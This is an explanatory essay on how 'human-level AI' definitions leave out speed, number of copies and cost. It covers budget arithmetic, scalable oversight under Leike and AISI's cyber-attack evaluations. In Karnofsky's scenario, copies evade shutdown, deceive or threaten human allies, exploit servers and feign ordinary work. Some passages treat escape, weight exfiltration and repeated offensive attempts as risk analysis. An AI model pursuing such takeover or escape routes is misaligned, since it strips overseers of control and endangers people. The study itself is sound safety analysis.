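# "Human-level AI" and the speed, number and cost of the systems it describes

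## What "human-level" leaves out

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that roughly matches a person across most mental work, not only in single fields such as chess or translation. Researchers, executives and forecasters often use the phrase interchangeably with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). It appears in forecasts of when such machines will arrive and in arguments about jobs, growth and whether people could control them. The phrase compares a machine with one person, which leaves open how fast the machine works, how many run at once and what each one costs. People who agree that human-level AI is coming can therefore picture very different things: something like a new colleague, a workforce the size of a country's, or a handful of machines too expensive for ordinary jobs.

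Suppose a company trains a model that can do everything a competent accountant does at a desk. In one case, the company has only enough hardware to run one instance, which takes two weeks to do accounts that a person finishes in one. The hardware and electricity for those two weeks cost more than the accountant earns in a year. In another, the company still runs only one instance, but on much faster hardware, and it does a forty-hour week of accounting in 48 minutes. In a third, hardware has become cheap, and a million instances work at an ordinary person's pace for a dollar an hour each. The model has the same skills in all three cases and "human-level" correctly describes it in each, but an accounting firm would react differently to each one.

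### At any cost, or at a person's cost

*Human-Level AI* (2014, revised 2022), a reference page by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. In the first, a human-level machine can do what a person can do at any cost and any speed, even if it costs ten billion dollars a year to run. In the second, it can replace the person, which means it is as cheap as the person and usable in the same situations.

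The any-cost reading suits questions about how people will react to the first human-level machine, or whether the machine might acquire resources illicitly and do damage with them. A system that steals what it needs does not have to compete on wages, so a high running cost protects people less than it would in a market. The human-cost reading suits questions about labour markets and very fast economic growth. An employer has little reason to replace an accountant with a machine at a thousand times the price, however good its work. AI Impacts also uses this reading to ask whether legitimate AI development could ramp up into an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

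Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, a post for AI Impacts, pointed out that an expensive human-level machine could plausibly come years before an affordable one, and that people often imagine the two arriving together only because they lack words to tell them apart. The length of the gap is hard to estimate. AI Impacts observed that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap. But it added that some do cost more and that an early system might also be much slower than a person, and it declined to give an estimate.

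The distinction separates the first of the three accountants from the million cheap ones. It works less well for the fast one because it includes speed only in connection with cost. Number comes up only briefly, where AI Impacts asks in what quantity and price range a machine must be available to count as human-level.

Grace also points out in her post that an AI system's abilities develop at different rates. By the time a system reaches human level at its last skill, the others will have had years to improve further, so a machine that matches people at everything will greatly exceed them at many things. In her example, a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been far better than any person at arithmetic. The term "human-level" suggests an equal, but the first machine to fit the term would more likely look superhuman.

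Scores from a decade later fit her argument. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted tests that psychologists use on people and gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57 out of 100. The model scored ten out of ten in both mathematics and reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Full marks represent the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so the test cannot measure how far a model exceeds that level in its strong subjects.

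On a looser reading, a machine is human-level once it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some things and has gaps in others. AI Impacts found this hard to define usefully. If the measure is what companies pay, for example, a microscope might count as human-level, because companies already pay more for certain machines than for a person.

### What the published definitions state

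AI Impacts has included price in its surveys from the start. The first paper in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defines "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It includes price because the social consequences would be profound if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people. An earlier questionnaire by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used the same term for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, but did not mention price.

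Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers in late 2023 when AI would meet the "better and more cheaply" definition, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. In the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date moved to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. AI that matches people at a higher cost could come earlier, so citing 2042 as the year AI first equals a person ignores the cost condition. The dates also do not imply that many such machines will be running. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the definition could be met in a year when nobody was using the machines.

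Respondents may not have weighed cost carefully. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, a nearly synonymous question, the even-odds date moved from 2047 to 2116. For the later round, Portfolio gives 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks. Both wordings included "more cheaply", so the comparison doesn't show how much that phrase affected the estimates.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. They call this a definition of human-level AI, not of "economy-level AI", and include affordability only in a separate category, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks more effectively and more affordably than people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, a full AGI does any desk job at least as well as the person who holds it, and "probably much faster and more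 cheaply". Speed and cost are likely extras in this definition, not requirements.

*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 conference paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, who wrote of systems that rival or surpass the brain "in complexity and speed". OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but states no price or speed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that a phrase such as "better than the average human" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Price and speed could perhaps count as conditions, but the number of systems fits none of the three, and none of the definitions above specifies it.

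### Terms

Capability means which tasks a system can complete and how well, not how fast, how often or how cheaply it completes them. Adding more machines does not necessarily provide a capability that each of them lacks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, relied on this point in a podcast in March 2026. Asked whether an AI could start a business and grow it to a value of a billion dollars, he said AGI had already arrived. Later, Kahn reports, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

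A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Training compute is the computation used once to produce the model, and inference compute is the computation used each time somebody runs it. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and any number of copies can run from the same weights at once if there are enough chips. Each further copy therefore adds inference compute but no training compute. Even so, Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference economics of language models* that total spending on inference has grown comparable to the original cost of training, and in some cases exceeds it.

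People already use copies in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* covers its own staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. By June 2026, users at the 99th percentile regularly got more than 60 hours of agent running time in a day, which requires at least three copies running at once for part of the day.

Speed is how many times faster than a person one copy of a system finishes a task whose steps must be done in order. At a speed of 50, one copy does 50 hours of such work in an hour. This is easily confused with the rate at which a model produces text, which suppliers advertise in tokens per second (a token is about three quarters of an English word). A model that writes quickly may still need a long stretch of reasoning, or several false starts, before it has an answer. The speed portion of the test by Hendrycks and colleagues consists of simple tasks such as reading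 a passage, doing short sums and reacting to a signal. GPT-5 did well at reading, writing and sums, but Hendrycks and colleagues add that it often takes a long time to answer when it reasons at length. Neither finding shows how fast it would complete a week's worth of accounting.

Cost per task is the total spent to get one acceptable result, including failed attempts and human checking. If each attempt costs $5 to run and $5 for a person to check, and half the attempts pass, an acceptable result takes two attempts and costs $20 on average, four times the price of a single run.

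A human-equivalent is the amount of AI running time that does as much work as one full-time worker, and a human-equivalent hour is the amount that does one hour of that worker's work. If the $20 task above would have taken a person two hours, the system costs $10 per human-equivalent hour. Analysts who lack task prices often start from tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how many tokens GPT-5 generates in a day, then divides by the number a human employee would "process" in a day. The result depends on that second figure, which nobody can observe directly.

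### How a budget ties speed, number and cost together

Let B be the money available per hour, and k the cost of one human-equivalent hour. The work that the money buys, in human-equivalents at work at the same time, is

W = B / k

The same work has to come from running copies. A copy at speed 1 does one human-equivalent hour of work per hour, and a copy at speed 50 does fifty, so

W = copies × speed

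Together, these give copies × speed = B / k. The formula rests on the large and disputed assumption that the work splits cleanly among copies. As bookkeeping, it still shows what a price does and does not determine.

Take a budget of $1 million an hour.

| Cost per human-equivalent hour | Human-equivalents (W) | Copies at human speed | Copies at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
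| $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

The two rows could describe the same model, with the same skills, before and after a hundredfold fall in its price. The model is equivalent to the workforce of a large company in the upper row, and to a department or twenty very fast workers in the lower row. Both rows are plausible because measured prices for human-level results vary widely by task.

These figures count work in progress at one moment. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while software can run for all 168, or 4.2 times as long. The 100,000 human-equivalents therefore do as much work in a week as 420,000 full-time employees. Published estimates of AI workforces differ by a factor of about four depending on whether they include this adjustment, so it is worth checking before comparing two of them.

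Running at $1 million an hour for all 168 hours of the week costs $168 million, though, against $40 million for a forty-hour week, so the cost of each hour of work has not changed. A company benefits if it owns its chips and would otherwise leave them idle at night, but a customer who pays by the token only gets the work done sooner.

The identity also shows that the words "more cheaply" in the survey definition imply a minimum number of human-equivalents for a given budget, which is a stronger claim than matching a person. A payroll of $1 million an hour hires 20,000 people at $50 an hour each. Any machine that does their work more cheaply gives more than 20,000 human-equivalents for the same money, provided that enough chips exist. The definition still leaves speed open, since 20,000 human-equivalents could be 20,000 copies at human pace or 400 at fifty times that pace.

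Someone can know that a system does what a person does without knowing how fast it runs, how many copies of it there are or what it costs. Once a budget is fixed, however, speed, number and price depend on one another. Anyone who assumes a million fast copies also assumes either a low price or a very large budget, whether or not they mention it. A fixed stock of chips has the same effect as a fixed budget.

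The table holds k constant as speed changes, but in practice faster copies cost more per unit of work. A chip running a language model must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. Copies served together can share one read, which lowers the cost per token. To make a single copy faster, an operator spreads the model over more chips so that each has less to read. The chips must then exchange partial results several times per layer, and the time they spend waiting grows with the number of chips, so past a certain point adding chips makes the copy slower.

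In Erdil's simplified version of this calculation, generating a token at the fastest possible speed costs about three times as much as the arithmetic alone. His fuller version, for Meta's open model Llama 3 70B on Nvidia's H100 chip, gives 107 tokens a second for each user at 27 cents per million tokens, and a maximum of 189 a second however much the customer pays. Newer chips raise the maximum, but there is still a limit that spending more cannot remove.

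The trade-off is steeper in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast considers a hypothetical large model on 1,000 chips of a kind it expects in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, for a total of 19.8 million tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350, for a total of 1.35 million. The second arrangement runs each copy thirty times faster but produces about 93 per cent fewer tokens, so each token costs roughly fifteen times as much. Both arrangements are extremes of an unbuilt system, and settings in between would lose less output. If k in the example above rose by the same factor, from $10 to $150, then $1 million an hour would buy about 6,700 human-equivalents, or some 130 copies at fifty times human speed, compared with 2,000 in the table.

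## The view that human-level systems can be managed as people are

Every large organisation manages people with human-level abilities. It does so imperfectly, but a company that employs an accountant can usually check the accounts, notice a fraud and dismiss the person responsible. A machine with only an accountant's abilities might seem to need nothing more. Written out, the reasoning is short:

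1. People of ability h are manageable.
2. The system has ability h.
3. Therefore the system is manageable.

The conclusion follows only if a system's ability alone determines how manageable it is. The accounting model that could run as one slow instance, one very fast instance or a million cheap ones shows why this is doubtful. A firm could review the slow instance's work as it reviews a junior employee's, but it would run out of senior accountants if it tried to review a million instances that way, even though each has the same ability.

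Four other assumptions could replace the missing premise. The system might run as one copy at human speed. Somebody might cap the number of copies. The institutions that supervise the work might grow along with the workforce. Or organisations might adopt the systems slowly enough for those institutions to adapt. People who hold the reassuring view rely on different assumptions, and some state theirs openly.

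### What makes a person manageable

The argument is an analogy that transfers a feature of people to machines. Machines differ from people in countless ways, most of which don't matter here. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote about analogy in the 1960s, asked which likenesses and differences between two things are causally connected to the feature being transferred. On this test, a difference defeats an analogy only if it bears on that feature.

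Running on silicon does not affect whether a supervisor can check a system's bookkeeping, and superhuman general knowledge probably makes little difference. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Filan asked Leike, then co-leading a safety project at OpenAI, whether it mattered that a "human-level" system would be far better than people at some things. Leike replied that a system that knows a lot of facts "isn't particularly scary". He was more concerned about whether it would lie, or try to copy itself out of the company's control.

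Speed affects how easily human-level systems can be managed. Suppose a manager needs one hour to check eight hours of an employee's work. A copy that works at fifty times human speed produces 400 hours of work in an eight-hour day, and checking that takes 50 hours. Fifty copies at human speed create the same backlog. A problem specific to speed is that a fast copy can finish a harmful series of steps before anyone has read the first one. Number matters separately because copies of one model share the same weights and may share the same inclinations, whereas an employee who plans a large fraud usually has to recruit colleagues, any of whom might report it. Price matters only indirectly, because it affects how many copies an organisation runs. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, bases his reply to the reassuring view on the number of copies.

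Other differences favour the supervisor. Leike told Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that developers can look inside a model, run all kinds of tests on it, change its internals and erase its memory. No employer can do any of this to an employee, so the comparison with staff can understate people's control as well as overstate it. But Leike also said that, while people are watching, a system that truly wants to help looks exactly the same as one that is only pretending.

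### OpenAI's human-level researcher

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a four-year project to align superintelligence, that is, to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. The company committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then. It planned to first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work and align more capable systems step by step.

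OpenAI said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, but it was optimistic about the first step. Existing techniques depend on people's ability to supervise AI, it wrote, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. That leaves open the possibility that people could supervise a system about as smart as they are. Leike told Wiblin that the project was "not picturing vastly powerful systems" and that it aimed to align one roughly as smart as the smartest people doing alignment research.

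So far Leike's claim is about ability and resembles the three-line argument, but he also explicitly discussed scale. In his conversation with Filan, he described handing over one type of task after another until AI systems did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people then spend time only on the remaining 1%, the same staff can produce up to 100 times as much research, and at 0.1% up to 1,000 times. He hoped for systems that do thousands of years' worth of work every week. A thousand years of work a week is the output of about 52,000 full-time researchers. He said the attraction of recruiting AI was that "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that run the models.

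Leike also told Filan that with "millions of virtual human equivalents" at work, people could not possibly look at all of the work and give detailed feedback, and would miss important bugs. He is therefore not assuming a single copy at human speed or a cap on the number of copies. His plan needs many fast copies, and it relies on supervision that grows with the workforce.

He proposed doing this through scalable oversight, a set of techniques in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. It rests on the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. A person may struggle to find a bug in a long program, but can often confirm one that a second model has pointed out. Developers first train that second model to write critiques, which is easier to supervise than writing the program. With the critic's help, the person can then supervise work they could not have judged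 alone, and developers can repeat the process with harder tasks.

Cost is another reason to want this. Suppose again that one hour of checking covers eight hours of work, and that the checker earns $50 an hour. Checking then adds $6.25 to each human-equivalent hour. If the AI costs $10 an hour, the total is $16.25, and a budget of $1 million an hour pays for about 61,500 human-equivalents instead of 100,000. If the price of the AI falls to $1, the total is still $7.25. The budget then pays for about 138,000 human-equivalents instead of a million, and about six-sevenths of it goes to the people who check. As AI gets cheaper, the pressure grows to let AI do the checking, or to check less.

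Leike proposed a way to measure whether AI assistance works. Researchers take a good answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show one of the two at random to a person, with or without an AI assistant, and record how often the person finds the flaw. They also train the model to tell good versions from flawed ones, and compare its accuracy with how often its written critiques mention the flaw. A large gap means that the model can detect problems that its critiques leave out. Leike argued that if the gap is small, another copy of the same model would probably expose a copy that planted hidden malicious code.

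Filan objected to the whole scheme on the grounds that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people. A person who worked with such a critic would get better at finding critiques that sound good, and would pass the error on to the next model. The model that learns to spot flaws might likewise learn to spot things that only look like flaws. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key things to figure out. He proposed trying the techniques and measuring the effect, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight catches it.

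Filan also put to Leike the criticism that an automated alignment researcher might be dangerous in itself, because it would have to be clever, creative, good at planning and expert in how AI systems go wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made a similar point in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, saying that such a researcher already "sounds like a dangerous system", even if some human tasks remain beyond it. This objection to the comparison with ordinary staff does not depend on speed and applies even to a single copy, because most employees are not experts in evading supervision.

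Leike treated it as an empirical question whether models learn to do useful research before they learn to deceive people or escape. Researchers could measure how good a model is at lying coherently, breaking security to reach its own weights, or persuading an engineer to send the weights out, and compare this with how useful it is for research. He also thought the model would not need long-term goals, because developers could give it small, self-contained tasks and piece the results together. Filan doubted this, because deciding what to research next seems to require the broader goal. Leike replied that developers could put that goal in the instructions and still train the model on people's judgement of each step.

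OpenAI's project ended before it could settle these questions. Booth (2024), in a TIME profile of Leike, reported that the company had disbanded the team and that Leike had left in May of that year, criticizing OpenAI's priorities. This is stronger evidence against OpenAI's commitment than against scalable oversight, but the oversight that would have to grow with millions of copies was still a research proposal when the team was disbanded.

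### Slow adoption as a limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. But they consider it neither accurate nor useful to view AI as a humanlike intelligence, and they compare it with electricity and the internet instead. Their case therefore does not rely on the first line of the three-line argument.

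"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that large economic and social effects will take decades, however quickly the technology improves. It separates the invention of better AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both of these from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and the gains took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. In areas such as medicine, safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

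This answers the argument from number. A developer may have enough chips for a million copies of an accounting model, but accounting firms still have to find uses for them, and the firms' tacit knowledge takes time to transfer. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect jobs to change along the way, with people spending more and more of their work controlling AI. Their view thus relies on institutions growing, and on adoption being slow enough to give them time to do so.

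In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many limits on AI's power are external to the systems, and that an AI cannot overcome these by improving its own design. They predicted slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, but said a disappointing model release is not evidence for their view. They also argued that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They noted that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument.

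In chess, large amounts of computation give a machine a decisive speed advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the same in forecasting political events, where they think trained teams with simple tools already extract almost everything the data allow. If they are right, a forecaster that thinks fifty times faster gains little, because it is limited by the information available about the world. The argument covers only tasks with such a limit, and it does not show that bookkeeping or programming has one.

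Some of their evidence is weaker now than when they published it. They cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and describe the public. AI companies can adopt their own systems without waiting for anyone else to reorganise, as the heavy use of Codex inside OpenAI shows. If large numbers of copies are first put to work inside the companies that make them, slow adoption elsewhere gives supervisors at those companies little extra time.

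Regulation can also arrive after the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the response to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part, as a model for how governments can respond to new dangers. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers. These addressed speed directly, which supports the view that institutions can adapt to machines that act faster than people. But regulators acted after the crash, an approach that works well for failures that a society can withstand once.

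Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and critic of predictions about AGI, co-wrote a paper that criticises human level as a yardstick, but the paper does not place him in this group. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) does not claim that human-level systems would be manageable, and its argument does not depend on that claim. It argues that people are specialists who only seem general to themselves, and that researchers should measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. This puts a speed into the definition, though it is the speed of learning and not of work.

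### Why success per run is a poor measure of danger

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the gap between what an AI system can do and what it does reliably, and in February 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, announced a paper that tries to quantify it. Unreliability is an obstacle for ordinary customers. A hospital, for example, cannot use a diagnostic tool that fails seven times in ten. Whether unreliability also protects people from misuse depends on what the person running the system loses when it fails, and on how many times that person can try again.

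The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested this kind of capability on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps. It succeeded 73% of the time on single expert-level exercises. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* described the model as "less effective" on complex attacks.

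That is correct for a single run, but an attacker can run the model repeatedly. Let p be the chance that one run succeeds. A run then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and 300 runs, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. One success takes 1/p runs on average, so if each run costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p. The table uses an illustrative cost of $1,000 per run.

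| Success per run | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 | $100,000 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 | $3,333 |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 4 | $1,667 |

An attacker can also check results more cheaply than an ordinary customer and loses less when a run fails. An accounting firm has to pay someone to check the accounts before it can tell a good run from a bad one. Someone who tries to take over a network usually finds out at once whether the attempt worked, at almost no cost. Bad accounts can harm a client, whereas a failed attack on an undefended network costs only the computing.

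AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so at three successes in ten runs, each success takes at most about 333 million tokens on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, which lowers the maximum to about 167 million. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. A claim that a system is "not yet dangerous" because it usually fails can therefore go out of date without the release of a new model.

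Ten runs are a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, by a standard statistical calculation. At 7%, an attacker would need about 40 runs, instead of nine, for a 95% chance of at least one success. The rise from three successes to six could partly be luck, although the first successes on the second network suggest a real improvement.

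The larger caveat is that the formula assumes each run has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. One way this can fail is that a success rate of 1% across many networks might mean the model always defeats one network in a hundred and never defeats the rest. In that case, 300 attempts on one randomly chosen network give a 1% chance of success, not 95%. Repetition is much more useful to an attacker who will accept any victim, who can try 300 different networks and again have about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

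Second, defenders react. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, so the institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a one-in-ten chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + 0.1 − 0.1p), with no other limit on attempts. For p = 1% this is about 9%, compared with near certainty if the attacker can never be shut out. For p = 30% it is still 81%. Good monitoring therefore protects much better against a system that rarely succeeds than against one that succeeds three times in ten.

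The same calculation applies inside an AI company. Leike proposes measuring how good a model is at escaping, which would give a rate for one copy on one attempt. If 1,000 test runs produce no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 copies making one attempt each would produce about 300 escapes. Copies of one model are not independent, because they tend to fail at the same things, so the actual number could be nearer zero or far higher. A company cannot judge the risk from the test result without also knowing how many copies it intends to run.

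## The view that a human-level system arrives as a large workforce

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares AI systems with roughly human abilities to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. He argues that both should worry people for the same reason, which is that they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. People who find human-level AI reassuring tend to picture an employee rather than a population. By "defeat" Karnofsky means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

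Karnofsky thinks an AI takeover is a danger even without a superintelligence that can invent weapons or manipulate people far better than any person can, though he also takes seriously the accounts that rely on one. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", developers keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether the systems would succeed. His post therefore does not estimate how likely they are to try.

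### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He takes his framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train and run AI of this kind. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. He puts training at 10^30 operations and running one copy at 10^14 operations per second. The computation that trained the system could therefore have run one copy for

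10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 317 million years. Divided among many copies, it is enough to run 317 million of them for a year each. Karnofsky rounds this to "several hundred million" and compares it with other workforces. It is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

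The result is an amount of running time, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the machines used for it can run 317 million copies at once. If it took four months, the machines must be three times as powerful, and they can run about 950 million.

Both inputs are guesses. The compute assumed for running each system is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, though Karnofsky notes that it is well within the margin of error. Using the central estimate with the same training compute reduces the workforce to about 32 million. Karnofsky says that using all of the report's central assumptions, which imply a later arrival and a larger training run, would instead increase the number.

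He treats several hundred million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, which might take the population into the billions. He also assumes each copy has skills comparable to those of highly paid scientists, software engineers and traders, so "human-level" in this argument means a top professional rather than an average person.

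Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off the servers would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of copies would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown. Copies could recruit human allies by deception, threats or honest promises, and the allies could rent servers in their own names. Copies could also exploit security holes in their employer's servers and pretend to do ordinary work while they pursued their own plans. If people had already given AI systems control of drones, the copies might defend a piece of territory. He describes these routes as speculative examples, and his argument does not depend on any one of them.

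Karnofsky does not think that capping the number of copies would remove the danger. If people ran only a few, the rest of the world's computers would be "dry tinder", in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase. A single copy could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and start earning money to rent more servers. Karnofsky considers this situation in many ways more dangerous, because the copies would face little competition for server space.

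### The same calculation for GPT-4

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, applied the idea to an existing model. His post, Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, starts from an outside estimate that OpenAI used 3×10^25 operations to train GPT-4. Davidson assumes that training took four months, or about 10 million seconds, so the hardware must have performed about 3×10^18 operations per second. He puts the cost of generating one token at 10^12 operations. The same hardware could then generate

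3×10^18 / 10^12 = 3 million tokens per second

At ten tokens a second for each task, that is 300,000 tasks at once.

Davidson derives the number of operations per token from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, under which developers get the most from a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes roughly two. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 6 × P × 20P = 120P² operations to train. If training takes 3×10^25 operations, P is 500 billion, and generating each token takes about 10^12 operations.

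The rule also explains why the estimated workforce is so large. A model of this size trains on about 10^13 tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. In the four months it took to train the model, the same hardware could therefore have generated 3×10^13 tokens. One copy running continuously at ten tokens a second generates only about 10^8 tokens in that time, so the hardware could run about 300,000 copies at once.

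Davidson then imagines a GPT-5 with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, and a GPT-6 that repeats the step. These hypothetical models need not match the products OpenAI later released under those names. Each step multiplies the training computation by 100 but the computation per token by only ten. If training still takes four months, the training hardware must also grow 100-fold, so it can run ten times as many parallel tasks with each larger model, 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

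Davidson converts tasks into workers only for the imagined GPT-6, so he does not claim that GPT-4 was equivalent to 300,000 workers. He supposes that each GPT-6 token is as useful for AI research as 0.1 seconds of thought by an average OpenAI researcher. OpenAI would then go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions, an increase of about 100,000 times. He thinks this workforce could, in less than a year, produce AI that could easily overthrow humanity. Unlike Karnofsky, he treats the large workforce as a way to reach superhuman systems.

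He also notes that 10 million copies at human speed could become 1 million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at 100 times. The total work is the same only if running copies faster costs nothing extra. Erdil's calculations showed that faster copies cost more per token, so the faster arrangements would do less work in total.

### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's figures

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a larger estimate in 2024. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that by 2027 developers could run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" as automated AI researchers. He counts both the training hardware and the much larger number of chips that companies use to serve customers. He also assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, and that a token from the best available model costs about as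 much to generate in 2027 as it did in 2024.

The first of these assumptions accounts for much of the difference between the published figures. One hundred tokens a minute is 1.7 a second, a sixth of the rate Davidson uses. At Davidson's rate, Aschenbrenner's 100 million would be about 17 million.

The estimate depends even more on the cost per token staying flat. Aschenbrenner expects training clusters about 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Under the Chinchilla rule alone, a training run 1,000 times larger makes each token about 32 times as expensive, which would cut the estimate from 100 million to about 3 million. He expects better algorithms to cancel the increase. His evidence is that in 2024 OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 than it had charged for GPT-3 at release, and that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the cost.

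With both changes, Aschenbrenner's figure falls to about half a million. That is still more than 1,000 times the few hundred researchers he thinks a leading AI company has, so his claim that AI research would speed up holds even if his original figure is 200 times too high. He expects a million times more research effort to make progress only about ten times faster, chiefly because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. A much smaller error would undermine Karnofsky's comparison with the world's population.

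Aschenbrenner also writes that developers could run 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed, with some loss of efficiency. He later expects 100 million researchers who each work at 100 times human speed, which would be 10 billion human-equivalents. That figure depends on a further speedup of ten to 100 times, which he expects the automated researchers to discover soon after they start work.

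Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition behind the phrase in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). By this definition, the computing resources used to train the model can run "millions of instances" of it, which he says matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. Each instance can absorb information and generate actions at roughly ten to 100 times human speed. Two million instances, for example, would do the work of 20 million to 200 million people, provided that each completes whole tasks as quickly as it reads and acts.

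Amodei adds that waiting for the physical world, or for the software it uses, may slow the model down. A copy that thinks 100 times faster than an accountant waits just as long for a bank's website to load. In the 2024 essay he used the example of biology, where cells take days to grow and animal experiments can take months. He guessed that powerful AI could make the most important discoveries at least ten times faster, but was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one. Researchers can run many projects at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

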